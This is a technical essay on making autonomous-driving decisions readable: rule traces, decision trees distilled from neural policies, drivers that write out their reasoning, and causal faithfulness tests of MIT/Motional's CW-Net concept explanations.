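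A decision not to act is easy to trace if a rule made it. Following the slow vehicle may look like doing nothing, but the trace can start from the firing of rule C. If the driver does nothing because no rule matched, there is no firing to trace back from, so the log should also record empty conflict sets. The engineer can then work out which condition failed for each rule that might have been expected to fire.

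Conditions that test for absence need similar care. If rule A tested only that there was no record of a vehicle in the middle lane, it would match whether the driver had seen an empty lane or had never looked, and the path would be the same in both cases. Johnson describes how Soar programmers avoid this problem by storing an explicit value, such as "unknown", for missing information. If the middle lane could be "clear", "occupied" or "unknown", rule A could require "clear", and the path would show that the driver had looked.

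Paths can also be too long to read. At 50 milliseconds per cycle, ten seconds of driving produces about 200 rule firings. In a driver like Salvucci's, many of these would repeat the three rules that adjust the wheel and pedals. An engineer could combine the repeated firings into one line, such as "followed for eight seconds while the headway fell from 2.1 to 1.4 seconds", and keep separate lines for changes of goal and choices between competing rules.

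Johnson doubted that shorter lists of rule firings would be enough. He noted that explanations based on such lists tend to fail because they give too much detail about the program and too little about why its designers built it that way. A typical run of his simulated pilot involved over 6,000 firings, but Debrief stored only several hundred records of the situation. His explanations left out rule names and gave only the facts that mattered. This makes them easier to read, but an engineer repairing the driver still needs to know which rule to change.

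Wan, Liu and colleagues shortened explanations automatically in *Mental Model Alignment*. They turned the behaviour of neural networks that play Atari games into behaviour trees, which are branching plans with a main plan and a backup. They then removed repeated checks and branches that contributed little to reproducing the network's behaviour, aiming for about four levels because human working memory is limited.

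The same approach would be risky for a driver. A check for a car coming the wrong way almost never affects what the driver does, so it contributes very little to reproducing the driver's usual behaviour and would be among the first parts deleted. Wan and colleagues also gave backup plans a higher priority for deletion than main plans. An engineer can safely shorten the displayed path but should keep the full path in storage.

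Finally, a condition written in words can hide a numerical threshold. "The gap is safe" may mean only that the nearest vehicle was more than 40 metres away, the distance Salvucci chose for his driver model. Soar's manual distinguishes between a record of the exact values that matched and a record of the limits that the rules placed on them. The reader of a path needs both records to see, for instance, that the gap was 41 metres and the rule required more than 40.

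With these numbers, an engineer can see that the rule ignored the other vehicle's speed. A car 41 metres behind will arrive in about four seconds if it is closing at 10 m/s, but in about two if it is closing at 20 m/s. If a program outside the rules calculates whether the gap is safe, as it would in NL2CA, only the answer "true" or "false" reaches the buffers. The trace then shows only whether the gap was judged safe, unless the engineer also logs the distance, the speed and the formula.

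## Readable decisions when a neural network still drives

When rules choose the action, an engineer can trace it back through a log of the rules that fired. In many drivers described as "cognitive", a neural network chooses the action and the cognitive part has another role, sometimes only during training. An engineer can distinguish these designs by removing the cognitive part while the car is driving and checking whether the action changes.

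In the rule-based driver of Deng and colleagues, nothing selects an action once the rules are removed. If removing the cognitive part of another driver never changes the action, that part may have improved the driving, but it can't explain why the car has just pulled out.

The test should replay many recorded situations, since a part that makes no difference on an empty road may matter behind a slow vehicle. Replacing the part with a neutral substitute is fairer than deleting it, because a network can fail simply because an input is missing. A changed action shows only that the part has some influence, and a person may still be unable to interpret that influence.

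### Rules, brain signals and a discarded teacher

Rahmani and colleagues describe SOAR-ACPPO, a lane-change driver, as a hybrid of Soar and deep reinforcement learning, but that label doesn't tell an engineer which of its decisions are readable. In one kind of hybrid, Soar's rules select "change lane" and a network trained with PPO works out the steering. Without the rules, the network has no manoeuvre to carry out. The engineer can read why the car changed lane, but not why it steered at that angle.

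In other hybrids, the rules only influence the network. Their output may be an input to the network, which may or may not change the action, or it may be part of the reward, in which case the rules have no role after training. A hybrid is therefore interpretable only in the decisions that its rules determine on the road.

Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, recorded the brain activity of 20 people driving in virtual reality behind a car that braked without warning. The electrical response 300 to 500 milliseconds after the event was larger when people had to brake themselves than when a computer worked the pedals. A small network then learned to predict from images of the scene whether a strong response would occur, with 82% accuracy.

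That prediction became part of the reward. At each step, the program subtracts the predicted probability of a strong response, a number between 0 and 1, and it subtracts 100 for a collision. The policy therefore learns to avoid situations that people would find demanding.

The finished policy takes three consecutive images, in which every pixel has a label such as "vehicle" or "road", and outputs a throttle or brake command. It doesn't use the brain-response predictor. An engineer can read the policy's second output, an estimate of the time to a collision, but the throttle or brake command doesn't depend on that estimate. The engineer can also read an attention map, which shows the parts of the image that the network weighted most. In the braking scene, the weight stayed on the vehicle in front.

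The brain-based reward improved the driving. In the braking scene, the policy scored 79 out of 100, compared with 16 for the same learning algorithm without that reward and 66 for a reward learned from people's rankings of short video clips. With five training runs per method and spreads of 31 and 39 points, the 13-point gap could easily be chance. The 63-point gap is less likely to be chance, but Zhuang and colleagues tested only two kinds of scene and needed a separate predictor for each.

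CoPhy is a more complicated case. In *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) further train a vision-language model (a neural network that takes images and text and produces text) on questions about driving. The model then describes each training scene in words, and another network turns the description into a vector, a list of numbers. The driving network learns to produce a similar vector from its cameras and lidar. The developers then discard the vision-language model because it is too slow for a car.

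The vision-language model has no effect at run time because it is no longer there, but the vector that replaced it does influence the car's actions. Wu and colleagues in effect ran the removal test when they swapped the vector for an encoded command. When the command was to run a red light in an emergency, a car that had been slowing down accelerated through the junction. However, the car produces only the vector's numbers, not a sentence that a person could read.

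The final selection is the part an engineer can read. CoPhy generates many candidate trajectories and gives each a cognitive score, which measures how well it fits the vector, and a physical score. It drops candidates whose cognitive score is below a threshold and follows the remaining one with the highest physical score. The record can therefore show that CoPhy dropped one trajectory for its low cognitive score and chose another for its physical score.

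The names of these scores are misleading. The physical score was trained on how close each trajectory came to an expert's recorded path, so it measures resemblance to that path. Explicit checks for collisions and leaving the road appear only in the reward used during reinforcement learning. CoPhy can draw overhead maps of the predicted traffic up to four seconds ahead, but it calculates the physical score from its internal state, not from the drawn map. The maps of Chen and colleagues have the same weakness.

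Wu and colleagues report results on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. Its main score is

score = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

"No collision" counts only crashes that are the tested car's fault, and benchmarks report the average score over all scenes as a number up to 100. CoPhy scored 91.4. In a series of simpler versions, copying the vision-language model's knowledge raised the score from 87.1 to 88.6, the cognitive score added 0.3, and reinforcement learning added 2.5. These comparisons show that the vision-language model was a useful teacher, but because the versions were trained separately, they don't show what the finished car relies on at a given moment.

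The first version of NAVSIM also replays other vehicles exactly as they originally moved. In the lane-change scene, the car on the right would never move over in response to the tested car, so the conflict couldn't arise. Wu and colleagues also tested CoPhy on a second version with reactive traffic, where it scored 86.1 on an extended scoring formula.

A smaller version of a vision-language model can also stay in the car. *Event-Adaptive Motion Planning with Distilled Vision-Language Model in Safety-Critical Situations* (2026) trains a small model on a large model's successful choices. The large model picks a driving strategy from a list, a controller carries it out in CARLA, and only the choices that avoid a collision become training examples. The small model then selects the strategy, so removing it would change the action. An engineer can read the name of the chosen strategy, but not why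 the model chose it.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

Distillation can also aim for a policy that a person can read. The usual form is a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an action. A tree for the slow vehicle might first test whether the vehicle ahead is moving slower than 5 m/s, then whether the middle lane is clear, and end in "change lane".

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which later papers on tree policies still use as a reference point. VIPER needs a trained network and an estimate of the total reward that would follow each action in each state.

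1. The network drives, and the program records each state together with the network's action.
2. The program gives each state a weight, which is the estimated reward for the network's action minus the estimated reward for the worst available action.
3. It draws a training set from the records so that states with a large weight appear more often. A standard algorithm fits a tree to this set.
4. The tree drives. It makes mistakes and reaches states that the network would have avoided. For each one, the program records what the network would have done.
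5. The new records join the old ones, and the program repeats steps 2 to 4. At the end it keeps the tree that performs best.

Suppose the car is behind the slow vehicle with no other traffic, and the network predicts a total reward of 52 for changing lane and 50 for following. The wrong choice would reduce the reward by only 2, so the weight is 2. If the car on the right has begun to move over, the predicted reward is still 50 for following but falls to −150 for changing lane, so the weight is 200. The second state is therefore 100 times as likely to enter the training set, which strongly favors a tree that uses one of its tests to check the car on the right.

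Step 4 matters just as much. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of training a decision tree to copy a network that steers along a curving lane. The network scored 478 points. A tree fitted once to recordings of the network scored −359, even with 256 leaves (the end points of the branches). A tree that also trained on the states it reached itself scored 395 with only 16 leaves. The first tree had presumably seen few examples of how to recover from its own errors.

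The weights are less meaningful for many driving networks. Networks trained with PPO and similar methods don't estimate the reward for every action, so Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability instead. If a network follows the car ahead with probability 0.98 and changes lane with probability 0.02, the weight is ln(0.98 / 0.02), or about 3.9. For probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, it is about 0.2. The weight therefore measures how strongly the network favors one action, and a situation where one choice leads to a crash can get a low weight if the network gives both actions similar probabilities.

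The weighting made the trees much smaller. In the video game Pong, VIPER's tree matched the network's perfect score with 769 nodes (tests and leaves together), while the same procedure without weights needed 7,967. An engineer can follow one path through the smaller tree, although few people would read all 769 nodes. A tree that copied a network controlling a simulated running robot needed 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly lower than the network.

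Later papers have looked for smaller trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best performance possible for their size. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) cuts branches from a distilled tree. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a distilled tree performs poorly when no tree approximates the network well, which may be the case for some networks.

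### When 99% agreement hides the crash

Fidelity measures how closely a copy follows the original:

fidelity = states where the tree and the network choose the same action / all states tested

Suppose a network makes 100 decisions behind the slow vehicle, all with a clear middle lane. In 99 of them, the right lane is empty and the network overtakes. In the other, a car on the right is moving toward the middle lane and the network waits. A tree with no test for the right lane overtakes every time, so it has 99% fidelity even though it makes the wrong decision in the only case with a conflict.

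Weighting the states as VIPER does would expose the problem. The 99 easy decisions each have a weight of 2 and the dangerous one has 200, so the tree scores 198 out of 398, or about 50%. But the weights are the network's estimates, so if the network underestimates a danger, the weighted fidelity score will count that danger too little.

Bastani and colleagues constructed an example to prove that a copy that agrees with the network more often can earn less reward. Their example resembles a corridor that the network enters in the middle. The network walks left and takes a side exit near the left end, which earns the full reward. One copy also walks left but misses the exit. Another walks right and collects a reward almost as large at the right end. If each walk takes 100 decisions and the full reward is 300, the first copy agrees with the network in 99% of its decisions but earns 0, while the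 second agrees in 1% and earns more than 299.

A real tree can also have such a flaw. In a simplified version of Pong, a distilled tree of 31 nodes got a perfect score over 50 games. A formal check then showed that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not fail in that case. Bastani and colleagues found the part of the tree responsible and repaired it by adding one test at the top, which would have been much harder in a network.

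The choice of test states also affects fidelity. Recordings of a cautious network's driving contain few emergencies, so a tree can agree with the network on all the recorded states without having learned what to do in an emergency. A careful report would give fidelity separately for states near a collision and include states that the tree reaches when it drives by itself.

The significance of a disagreement between the tree and the network depends on which one controls the car. If the tree has replaced the network, a disagreement changes the car's behaviour, possibly dangerously, but the path through the tree still shows how the action was chosen. If the network still drives, the tree is a surrogate model, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as an interpretable substitute for an opaque policy. In that case, the tree's explanation is false whenever the two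 disagree. Even when they agree, the tree may have reached the same action by testing something the network did not use. A surrogate also fails the removal test, because the network drives the same way without it.

### Trees that learn to drive without a teacher

Training a tree directly avoids the question of fidelity, because there is no network to copy. But this is difficult because reinforcement learning usually works by making small changes to weights, and a small change to a yes-or-no test either has no effect or flips the decision. *SPOT* (2025) adds that a tree policy can't be judged on a fixed list of correct answers, because each action changes the situations that follow.

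One solution is to make the tests soft during training. A soft test multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and gives a probability of branching left or right, so small changes to the weights have small effects. After training, the developer hardens the tree by keeping only the largest weight in each test and turning the probability into a definite answer.

Hardening can ruin the policy. Suppose a soft test favours changing lane when

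2 × (time lost behind the slow vehicle) − 1.9 × (sideways speed of the car on the right) > 0

With illustrative values of 3 and 4, the sum is 6 − 7.6 = −1.6, and the car stays. Hardening removes the second term because its weight is slightly smaller, so the sum becomes 6 and the car pulls out. Paleja and colleagues saw this kind of failure in the lane-keeping task, where a soft tree earned 465 points before hardening and about −43,500 afterwards.

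Their own method hardens the tree at every step of training. Each test uses one input and has a definite result, but the update treats the test as though it were still soft. The policy therefore collects its training rewards in the same form in which it will later drive. Each leaf contains a short formula for the steering or acceleration, with at most two inputs in the version shown below.

The table compares average rewards in four simulated driving tasks. In the last three, the car has to keep traffic flowing on a one-lane ring, on a ring with several lanes, and on a figure-eight road where vehicles cross in the middle.

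| | Lane keeping | One-lane ring | Multi-lane ring | Figure-eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large neural network | 478 | 122 | 1,012 | 1,104 |
| Tree copied from recordings | −359 | 123 | 503 | 831 |
| Tree copied with its own states | 395 | 122 | 1,249 | 1,114 |
| Soft tree hardened after training | −43,526 | 68 | 665 | 323 |
| Tree hardened during training | 459 | 122 | 1,280 | 1,089 |

The directly trained tree has 16 leaves, so four tests and a formula determine any action. For lane keeping, it uses 125 numbers, compared with the large network's 69,377, and earns about 4% less reward. Paleja and colleagues claim in their abstract that their trees outperform the alternatives by up to 33%. That figure matches the multi-lane ring result only when the tree is compared with the average of three networks. The tree beats the best of the three, which scored 1,240, by about 3%.

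A well-made copied tree does nearly as well as one trained directly. In lane keeping, the copied tree scores 64 points lower, but that gap comes from the formulas at the directly trained tree's leaves. When Paleja and colleagues directly trained a tree with fixed outputs at its leaves, like the copied tree's, it scored 374 against the copy's 395.

These trees are easier to read than a cognitive driver's rules in one respect. Exactly one path through the tree matches each situation, so there is no conflict set, no learned utility and, once training is over, no random draw. To explain why the car didn't change lane, an engineer can point to the test where the path branched away from that action. *SPOT* calls a small tree "simulatable", meaning a person can work through it by hand.

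However, the tasks reward lane keeping or traffic flow, and none is designed around a sudden conflict between two cars. The inputs are exact positions and speeds, as they were for Deng and colleagues. The paths also test raw quantities, so one might check a vehicle's position along the ring, whereas a driver would talk about a gap.

*Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) trains a decision tree with PPO, adding a penalty that pushes each test to rely on only a few inputs. A neural network helps calculate advantages during training but has no part in choosing actions, so the design would pass the removal test, although its methods are not specific to driving.

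*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a car in a highway simulator with two or three lanes. A filter called a shield blocks any action that would bring the car within 20 metres of another vehicle, and decision trees describe the shield. An engineer can read from the trees why the shield ruled out a lane change, but not why the learned policy preferred one of the permitted actions. Splitting the explanation into several levels of trees usually made it more compact than a single tree.

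### Drivers that write before they steer

Other developers keep the large network and train it to produce written reasoning. In the lane-change scene, it might produce "The car on the right is moving towards the middle lane, so stay behind the slow vehicle." The network then outputs a trajectory, a series of positions for the car to follow.

In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a vision-language model takes camera images from several moments and the car's recent motion, and produces its reasoning as text, one piece at a time, followed by a coded trajectory. A separate decoder turns the code into 64 positions covering about six seconds. Each part of the sequence can depend on everything before it, so the reasoning can affect the trajectory, but the design doesn't guarantee that it does.

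NVIDIA built the driver from a vision-language model already trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about images, including 24,700 about driving videos. The model next learned to predict trajectories, and then to imitate a set of written explanations called the Chain of Causation. Reinforcement learning came last, with rewards for the quality of the reasoning, agreement between the reasoning and the action, and the trajectory.

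The written examples matter because earlier collections had obvious faults. *Alpamayo-R1* lists explanations that only advise caution, and others that cite sunny weather or wide roads as causes. Some mention events that happened after the driving decision, because their writers had seen the whole video. For the Chain of Causation, people and automatic tools together linked each decision to evidence visible before it.

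*Alpamayo-R1* reports up to 12% better planning accuracy on challenging cases than a version that outputs only trajectories. In simulation, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. The whole calculation took 99 milliseconds in a test car, which is fast enough for real-time driving.

*Alpamayo-R1* also reports that reinforcement learning raised reasoning quality by 45%. This is weaker evidence, because large reasoning models both supplied the training feedback and scored the result, and an explanation that scores well may still give the wrong reason. Agreement between reasoning and action rose by 37%, which makes the text a better guide to what the car will do, but not necessarily to why it does it.

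*AdaThinkDrive* shows more directly what the reasoning step contributes. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) first trained a vision-language model on questions about driving. They then gave it two correct responses to every scene, one with reasoning and one with only a trajectory, so that it could produce either.

The reasoning examples identify the vehicles that matter, including two categories: those likely to merge into the car's lane and those whose predicted path crosses the car's own. In the lane-change scene, these categories could draw attention to the car on the right, which rules A and C leave out.

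In the last stage, the program samples several responses to a scene and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The reward has four parts:

- the NAVSIM score of the trajectory
- a check that the output has the required format
- the distance between the end of the trajectory and the end of the recorded one, with full marks below 2 metres
- a bonus for reasoning in scenes where it helps and for omitting it elsewhere

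To award the bonus, the program starts with a label that marks the scene as simple or challenging based on nearby road edges and important vehicles, but overrides it if the other mode proves better. In a scene labeled simple, for example, reasoning gets the bonus only if most sampled responses used it, those responses scored higher on average than the rest, and their average exceeded 0.9.

None of the four parts checks whether the reasoning is true. A response that blames the wrong vehicle is not penalized if its trajectory is good. *Alpamayo-R1* at least rewards agreement between text and action.

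The finished driver scored 90.3 on NAVSIM, compared with 88.3 for a version that never reasons and 88.9 for one that always reasons. Most of the gain came from reasoning selectively. In an earlier comparison, Luo and colleagues had found that reasoning made trajectories worse in simple scenes and better in complex ones.

This selectivity limits what a person can read. AdaThinkDrive produced reasoning in 96% of challenging scenes, but in 84% of simple ones it produced a trajectory without any written reasoning. A crash can begin in a scene that the network treated as simple, and investigators would then lack the explanation they most needed.

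CoPhy, which uses no text at run time, scored about one point higher than AdaThinkDrive on the same formula. The comparison is imperfect because CoPhy also uses lidar, while AdaThinkDrive relies on a front camera. Still, the result gives little reason to think a car has to write out its reasoning to do well on this benchmark.

### The argument for keeping the network

A rule-based driver on a real road also depends on neural networks to turn camera images into statements such as "the middle lane is clear". It differs from a neural driver in how much information reaches the decision step. If a mattress falls from the slow vehicle, or a police officer waves traffic into another lane, a driver built with NL2CA can respond only if its list of variables covers the event. The trees of Paleja and colleagues have the same limit, since they can test only the numbers given to them as input.

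A driver like *Alpamayo-R1* takes images as input and can respond to a mattress on the road without anyone having written a rule about mattresses. It can also mention the mattress in its reasoning, since ordinary language has a word for almost anything on a road. NVIDIA reports the largest gains over its earlier designs in rare, safety-critical situations, where a fixed list of conditions is most likely to miss something. A separate program may also be able to use the reasoning text to check the plan before the car acts on it.

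This is a strong argument, and the small experiments with rule-based drivers do little to weaken it, because the simulator gave those drivers exact descriptions of their surroundings. However, the published gains come from comparing one neural driver with another. Neither NVIDIA's headline results nor those of Luo and colleagues include a rule-based driver with good perception, so they don't show how much safety a developer would lose by choosing one.

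Some designs try to combine both approaches. In *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025), one module extracts readable features, and a decision tree adapted from the work of Paleja and colleagues uses them to choose the action. Each test in the finished tree uses a single feature, so a person can follow the decision from the features onwards, much as with a network that passes its decision through a layer of named concepts. Any error in the features still carries through to the tree.

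## Whether the stated reasons cause the action

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives caused the action, plausible if people find it convincing, and true if the facts it states about the road are correct. The lane-change scene and a few variations on it include explanations that have some of these properties but not others.

| What happened | Explanation given | Faithful | Plausible | True |
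|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules A and C both matched and the random draw selected rule C, while a car on the right was moving over | "The car waited because another car was moving over" | No | Yes | Yes |
| The perception software missed a car in the middle lane, and rule A fired | "The car pulled out because the middle lane was clear" | Yes | Yes | No |
| The perception software took a shadow for a stopped vehicle, and the car braked on an empty road | "The car braked because of a stopped vehicle ahead" | Yes | No | No |
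| A decision tree tested the car's position along the road | "The car slowed down because it had passed the 40-metre mark" | Yes | No | Yes |

Researchers can measure plausibility just by asking people, but it is of little use to a crash investigator. The first explanation in the table could do the most harm, because an engineer who accepts it will conclude that the driver takes account of the right lane and will leave rules A and C unchanged.

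### Changing a reason to see whether the action changes

To test whether an explanation is faithful, an engineer can change the stated reason, keep everything else the same, and see whether the action changes. For a driver that chooses at random between matching rules, the comparison is between two probabilities:

effect = P(action, reason as recorded) − P(action, reason changed)

The driver whose utilities are 6.2 for rule A and 5.7 for rule C pulls out with a probability of 0.59 when a slow vehicle is ahead and the middle lane is clear. If the engineer changes "clear" to "occupied", rule A no longer matches and the probability falls to 0, so the clear lane has an effect of 0.59. Adding or removing a car in the right lane leaves the probability at 0.59, so that car has no effect.

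The engineer has to make the change deliberately because recordings of ordinary driving can be misleading. If cars appear in the right lane mostly in heavy traffic, when the middle lane is also full, the driver will usually follow the car ahead when there is a car on the right. In the recordings, the driver would then seem to respond to the car on the right, even though none of its rules depend on that car.

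An engineer can easily change one value in a program and keep everything else the same. This is harder on a road, where removing a vehicle also removes its shadow and reveals whatever was behind it.

### Where a rule-based path begins and ends

In a rule-based driver, the symbols recorded in a reasoning path cause the choice of rule. The program matches its rules against those same symbols in its buffers, so editing a symbol changes which rules can fire. If the log is complete and includes the utilities and the random draw, the engineer doesn't need a new experiment to check each path.

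The path records only what happens inside the program, so it can be accurate even when the program is wrong about the road. Suppose the car on the right has already moved halfway into the middle lane. The perception software reports a vehicle only when its score is above 0.5, and it gives this car 0.45, so "middle lane clear" enters the buffer. Rule A fires, and the two cars collide. The path lists a slow vehicle ahead, a clear middle lane, rule A and a lane change, which is an accurate record of what the program did.

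Two interventions show that the rules worked as written and the error was in perception. If the engineer changes the symbol to "occupied" and reruns the cycle, rule A no longer applies and the car stays in its lane, so the symbol caused the lane change. If the engineer instead erases the second car from the camera images, the driver behaves as before, because the software had already missed that car.

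If the log had stored the score of 0.45 beside the word "clear", an engineer would have found the error sooner. But a neural network produced that score, so tracing the path back to it leads to the kind of unreadable calculation that the rules were meant to replace.

The car's action can also differ from the one the rules chose, because a controller still has to carry out the command and many cars have an emergency system that can override it. Suppose rule A issues a lane-change command, but the emergency brake cuts in because the car on the right is now too close. An observer sees the car slow down and may credit the driver with caution, although its reasoning path ends in "change lane". To avoid this mistake, the log should include the command the rules issued, the command that reached the wheels and brakes, and the system that sent the second command.

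### A neural planner that decides through named concepts

A robotaxi has shown both gaps in practice. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, describe the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional built to explain a neural planner. *Nature* published the work in September 2026. The planner chooses a trajectory as follows:

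1. The perception software supplies a description of the scene, with the road users, the map and the route.
2. A network proposes several candidate trajectories.
3. Another network combines each candidate with the scene to produce a vector, z.
4. A concept layer, C, turns the vector into a score for each of a list of named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".
5. A final layer, R′, turns the concept scores into one number, the candidate's estimated reward.

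The car follows the candidate with the highest value of R′(C(z)). In the original planner, a single layer calculated the reward directly from z. CW-Net replaces that layer with steps 4 and 5 and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

The final layer receives only the concept scores, so anything that influences the choice among the candidates must pass through them. Kenny and colleagues therefore call the explanations causally faithful. Tomov (2026) likewise writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's own account, that if the car brakes, a given concept triggered it.

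The planner compares candidate trajectories, but the dashboard shows only the winner's concept scores, as percentages, so it only partly explains the choice. Suppose "close to another vehicle" scores 40% for following the slow vehicle and 70% for pulling out. The dashboard would show 40%, although the car follows because of the difference between the two scores. To see why the car didn't pull out, a reader also needs the losing candidate's scores, just as a reader of a rule-based path needs the rules that matched but didn't fire.

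The original planner learned from 80 hours of expert human driving by inverse reinforcement learning, so its reward measures how closely a trajectory resembles what a person would do. Kenny and colleagues then trained the two new layers together, the concept layer to match labels for types of scene and the final layer to prefer the trajectories the original planner chose. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training set had 130 million examples, each with several labelled concepts.

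In simulations based on nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives, the planner drove almost identically with and without CW-Net, differing by less than 1% on every measure. Both versions were competitive with the leading entries in the nuPlan challenge but had some trouble starting from a standstill.

The concept scores were much less accurate. In the 2024 preprint, the concept layer detected 77% of the cases where a concept applied, but when it reported a concept, it was right only 23% of the time. Incomplete labels may account for some of these apparent false alarms, since a scene labeled as one type can also fit others. Even so, someone watching the dashboard should treat "close to cyclist" as information about the planner, not as reliable evidence that a cyclist is nearby.

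### The traffic cone, the cyclist and the parked cars

Kenny and colleagues put CW-Net in a real car on a closed course and a private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. The car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone. The driver assumed the cone was the cause, but CW-Net's score for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose sharply just before each stop, even though there was no vehicle ahead.

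The researchers removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place. The speed and concept score curves also closely matched the earlier ones. The measured distances between the curves were 1.12 and 1.6, compared with an average of more than 200 for randomly chosen events.

Changing the cone was a good intervention, and it rules out the cone as the reason the car stopped. It supports the alternative explanation only indirectly, because the researchers didn't change the concept score. A direct test would replay the approach with the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" held near zero and check whether the car kept driving. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can show that the car stopped because the scene resembled training scenes with a stopped vehicle, but can't explain why it classed them as similar.

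The cyclist case is more worrying because the car appeared to drive well. It stopped safely for a cyclist in every test, but its score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. After noticing the score, the driver became more cautious and began switching on the self-driving mode at lower speeds.

A later analysis showed that the caution was justified. The perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and chose trajectories that would have hit the rider. A separate rule-based safety system overrode the planner and stopped the car. Without the low score, everyone present might have taken the stops as evidence that the planner could handle cyclists.

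But the low score alone didn't establish this. An error-prone concept layer could give a low score even if the planner had accounted for the cyclist through another concept. The investigators had to examine the planner's inputs to find the fault. Kenny and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that the training scenes may have included too few cyclists, but more scenes would hardly have helped a planner that received no suitable information about them.

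In the remaining case, the car stopped short of a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver attributed the stop to the zone, but the dashboard showed a high score for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from parked vehicles, the score fell and the car set off again.

This is the weakest of the three cases as evidence of faithfulness. The test used a variant of CW-Net that calculates the concept scores alongside the decision but doesn't use them to make it, so the scores couldn't have caused the stop. They could still have correctly indicated what did. Moving the car probably also changed its position relative to the zone, so the test doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

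### Whether people predicted the car better

Kenny and colleagues also showed the three road cases to 120 people online. One group saw CW-Net's explanations and the other saw generic ones. Both groups then rated how much they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken idea of what the car was doing. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones, a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations.

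The effect is large, but this experiment measures persuasion more than understanding. A confident explanation that gave the wrong cause might also have led people to abandon the driver's idea. Asking people to predict what the car will do next is a better test, because a false explanation should make their predictions worse.

The published version includes studies of this kind. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another analysed data from 99 participants and compared the concept display with speed and steering information. People who saw the concepts predicted the car's behaviour better, including during surprising events. The 99-person study used recordings from public roads with a person driving, so its participants weren't supervising a car that was acting on its own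 plans.

None of these studies measured whether the display prevents crashes. According to The Rundown, the researchers' project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept and warns that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. A safety driver has little time in the lane-change scene, where two cars are already heading for the same piece of road.

### What else a concept score can carry

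CW-Net's design guarantees that the concept scores determine the choice among the candidates, but not that each score contains only what its label names. Because a score can take many values, the network can use small differences between them to pass on other information, which researchers call leakage.

Suppose the list of concepts leaves out a car moving over from the right lane, but the planner needs that information to copy the original planner's choices. During training, the concept layer could learn to score "close to cyclist" at 0.02 when the right lane is quiet and 0.04 when a car is moving over from it. Both scores correctly indicate that there is no cyclist. If the final layer subtracts 100 times this score, the difference lowers the reward by 2 points, which may be enough to make the car wait. The dashboard would show 2% in one case and 4% in the other, without showing that the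 car waited because of the one on the right.

The training method rewards this kind of coding because the concept layer and the final layer are trained together to reproduce another planner's decisions. The driving results are also consistent with it. A concept layer whose reports were right only 23% of the time made less than 1% difference to the driving, so its scores probably carried useful information beyond their labels.

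Leakage is less likely in a rule-based driver. A condition such as "middle lane clear" is either true or false, and reinforcement learning changes only the utilities of the rules, so training can't make the condition encode other information. This protection would weaken if a developer trained the perception software and the choice of rules together.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats leakage as a known defect of such networks and proposes ways to measure it. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues instead that the evidence that leakage harms interpretability is often inconclusive. There is a practical case for tolerating some leakage, because no list of concepts covers everything on a road and a planner limited to the listed concepts would ignore the rest. But this argument concerns how well the car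 drives, and it doesn't help an investigator who has to decide whether "close to cyclist" at 4% meant anything.

Kenny and colleagues base their argument for faithfulness on the network's design, which doesn't answer this objection. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) address it more directly in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, which has the same senior author as the CW-Net paper, Julie Shah. They tested CW-Net by intervention in two simulated tasks: a racing game with the concepts "left", "right" and "straight", and a task in which one aircraft follows another.

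The experiment mixed values from different recorded situations into artificial sets of concept scores, ran only the final part of the network on them, and measured how far the output moved. The measure counts a concept's influence while its own label stays the same and another concept changes. A concept that is absent throughout should then have no influence, so nearly all of the effect should come from concepts that are present. The table shows the share of the effect that did, for CW-Net and for CCW-Net, the paper's own design.

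| | Racing game | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if all concepts had equal influence | 33% | 50% |
| CW-Net | 33.1% | 50.0% |
| CCW-Net without its causal training goals | 87.5% | 88.1% |
| CCW-Net | 89.8% | 94.5% |

CW-Net identified the concepts correctly over 90% of the time in the aircraft task and 90% in the racing game, yet the concepts it marked as present had no more influence on the action than the others. A person who read "left" on the display would have learned which way the track was turning, but little about which score was affecting the steering. These tasks were small, with three or four concepts, so the result could differ for Motional's planner.

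Most of CCW-Net's improvement comes from its structure, which pushes the representation of an absent concept towards zero so that it contributes nothing. The training goals add a little more by requiring that absent concepts have no effect, that the present concepts are enough to reproduce the expert's action, and that the effects of separate concepts add up to the total effect.

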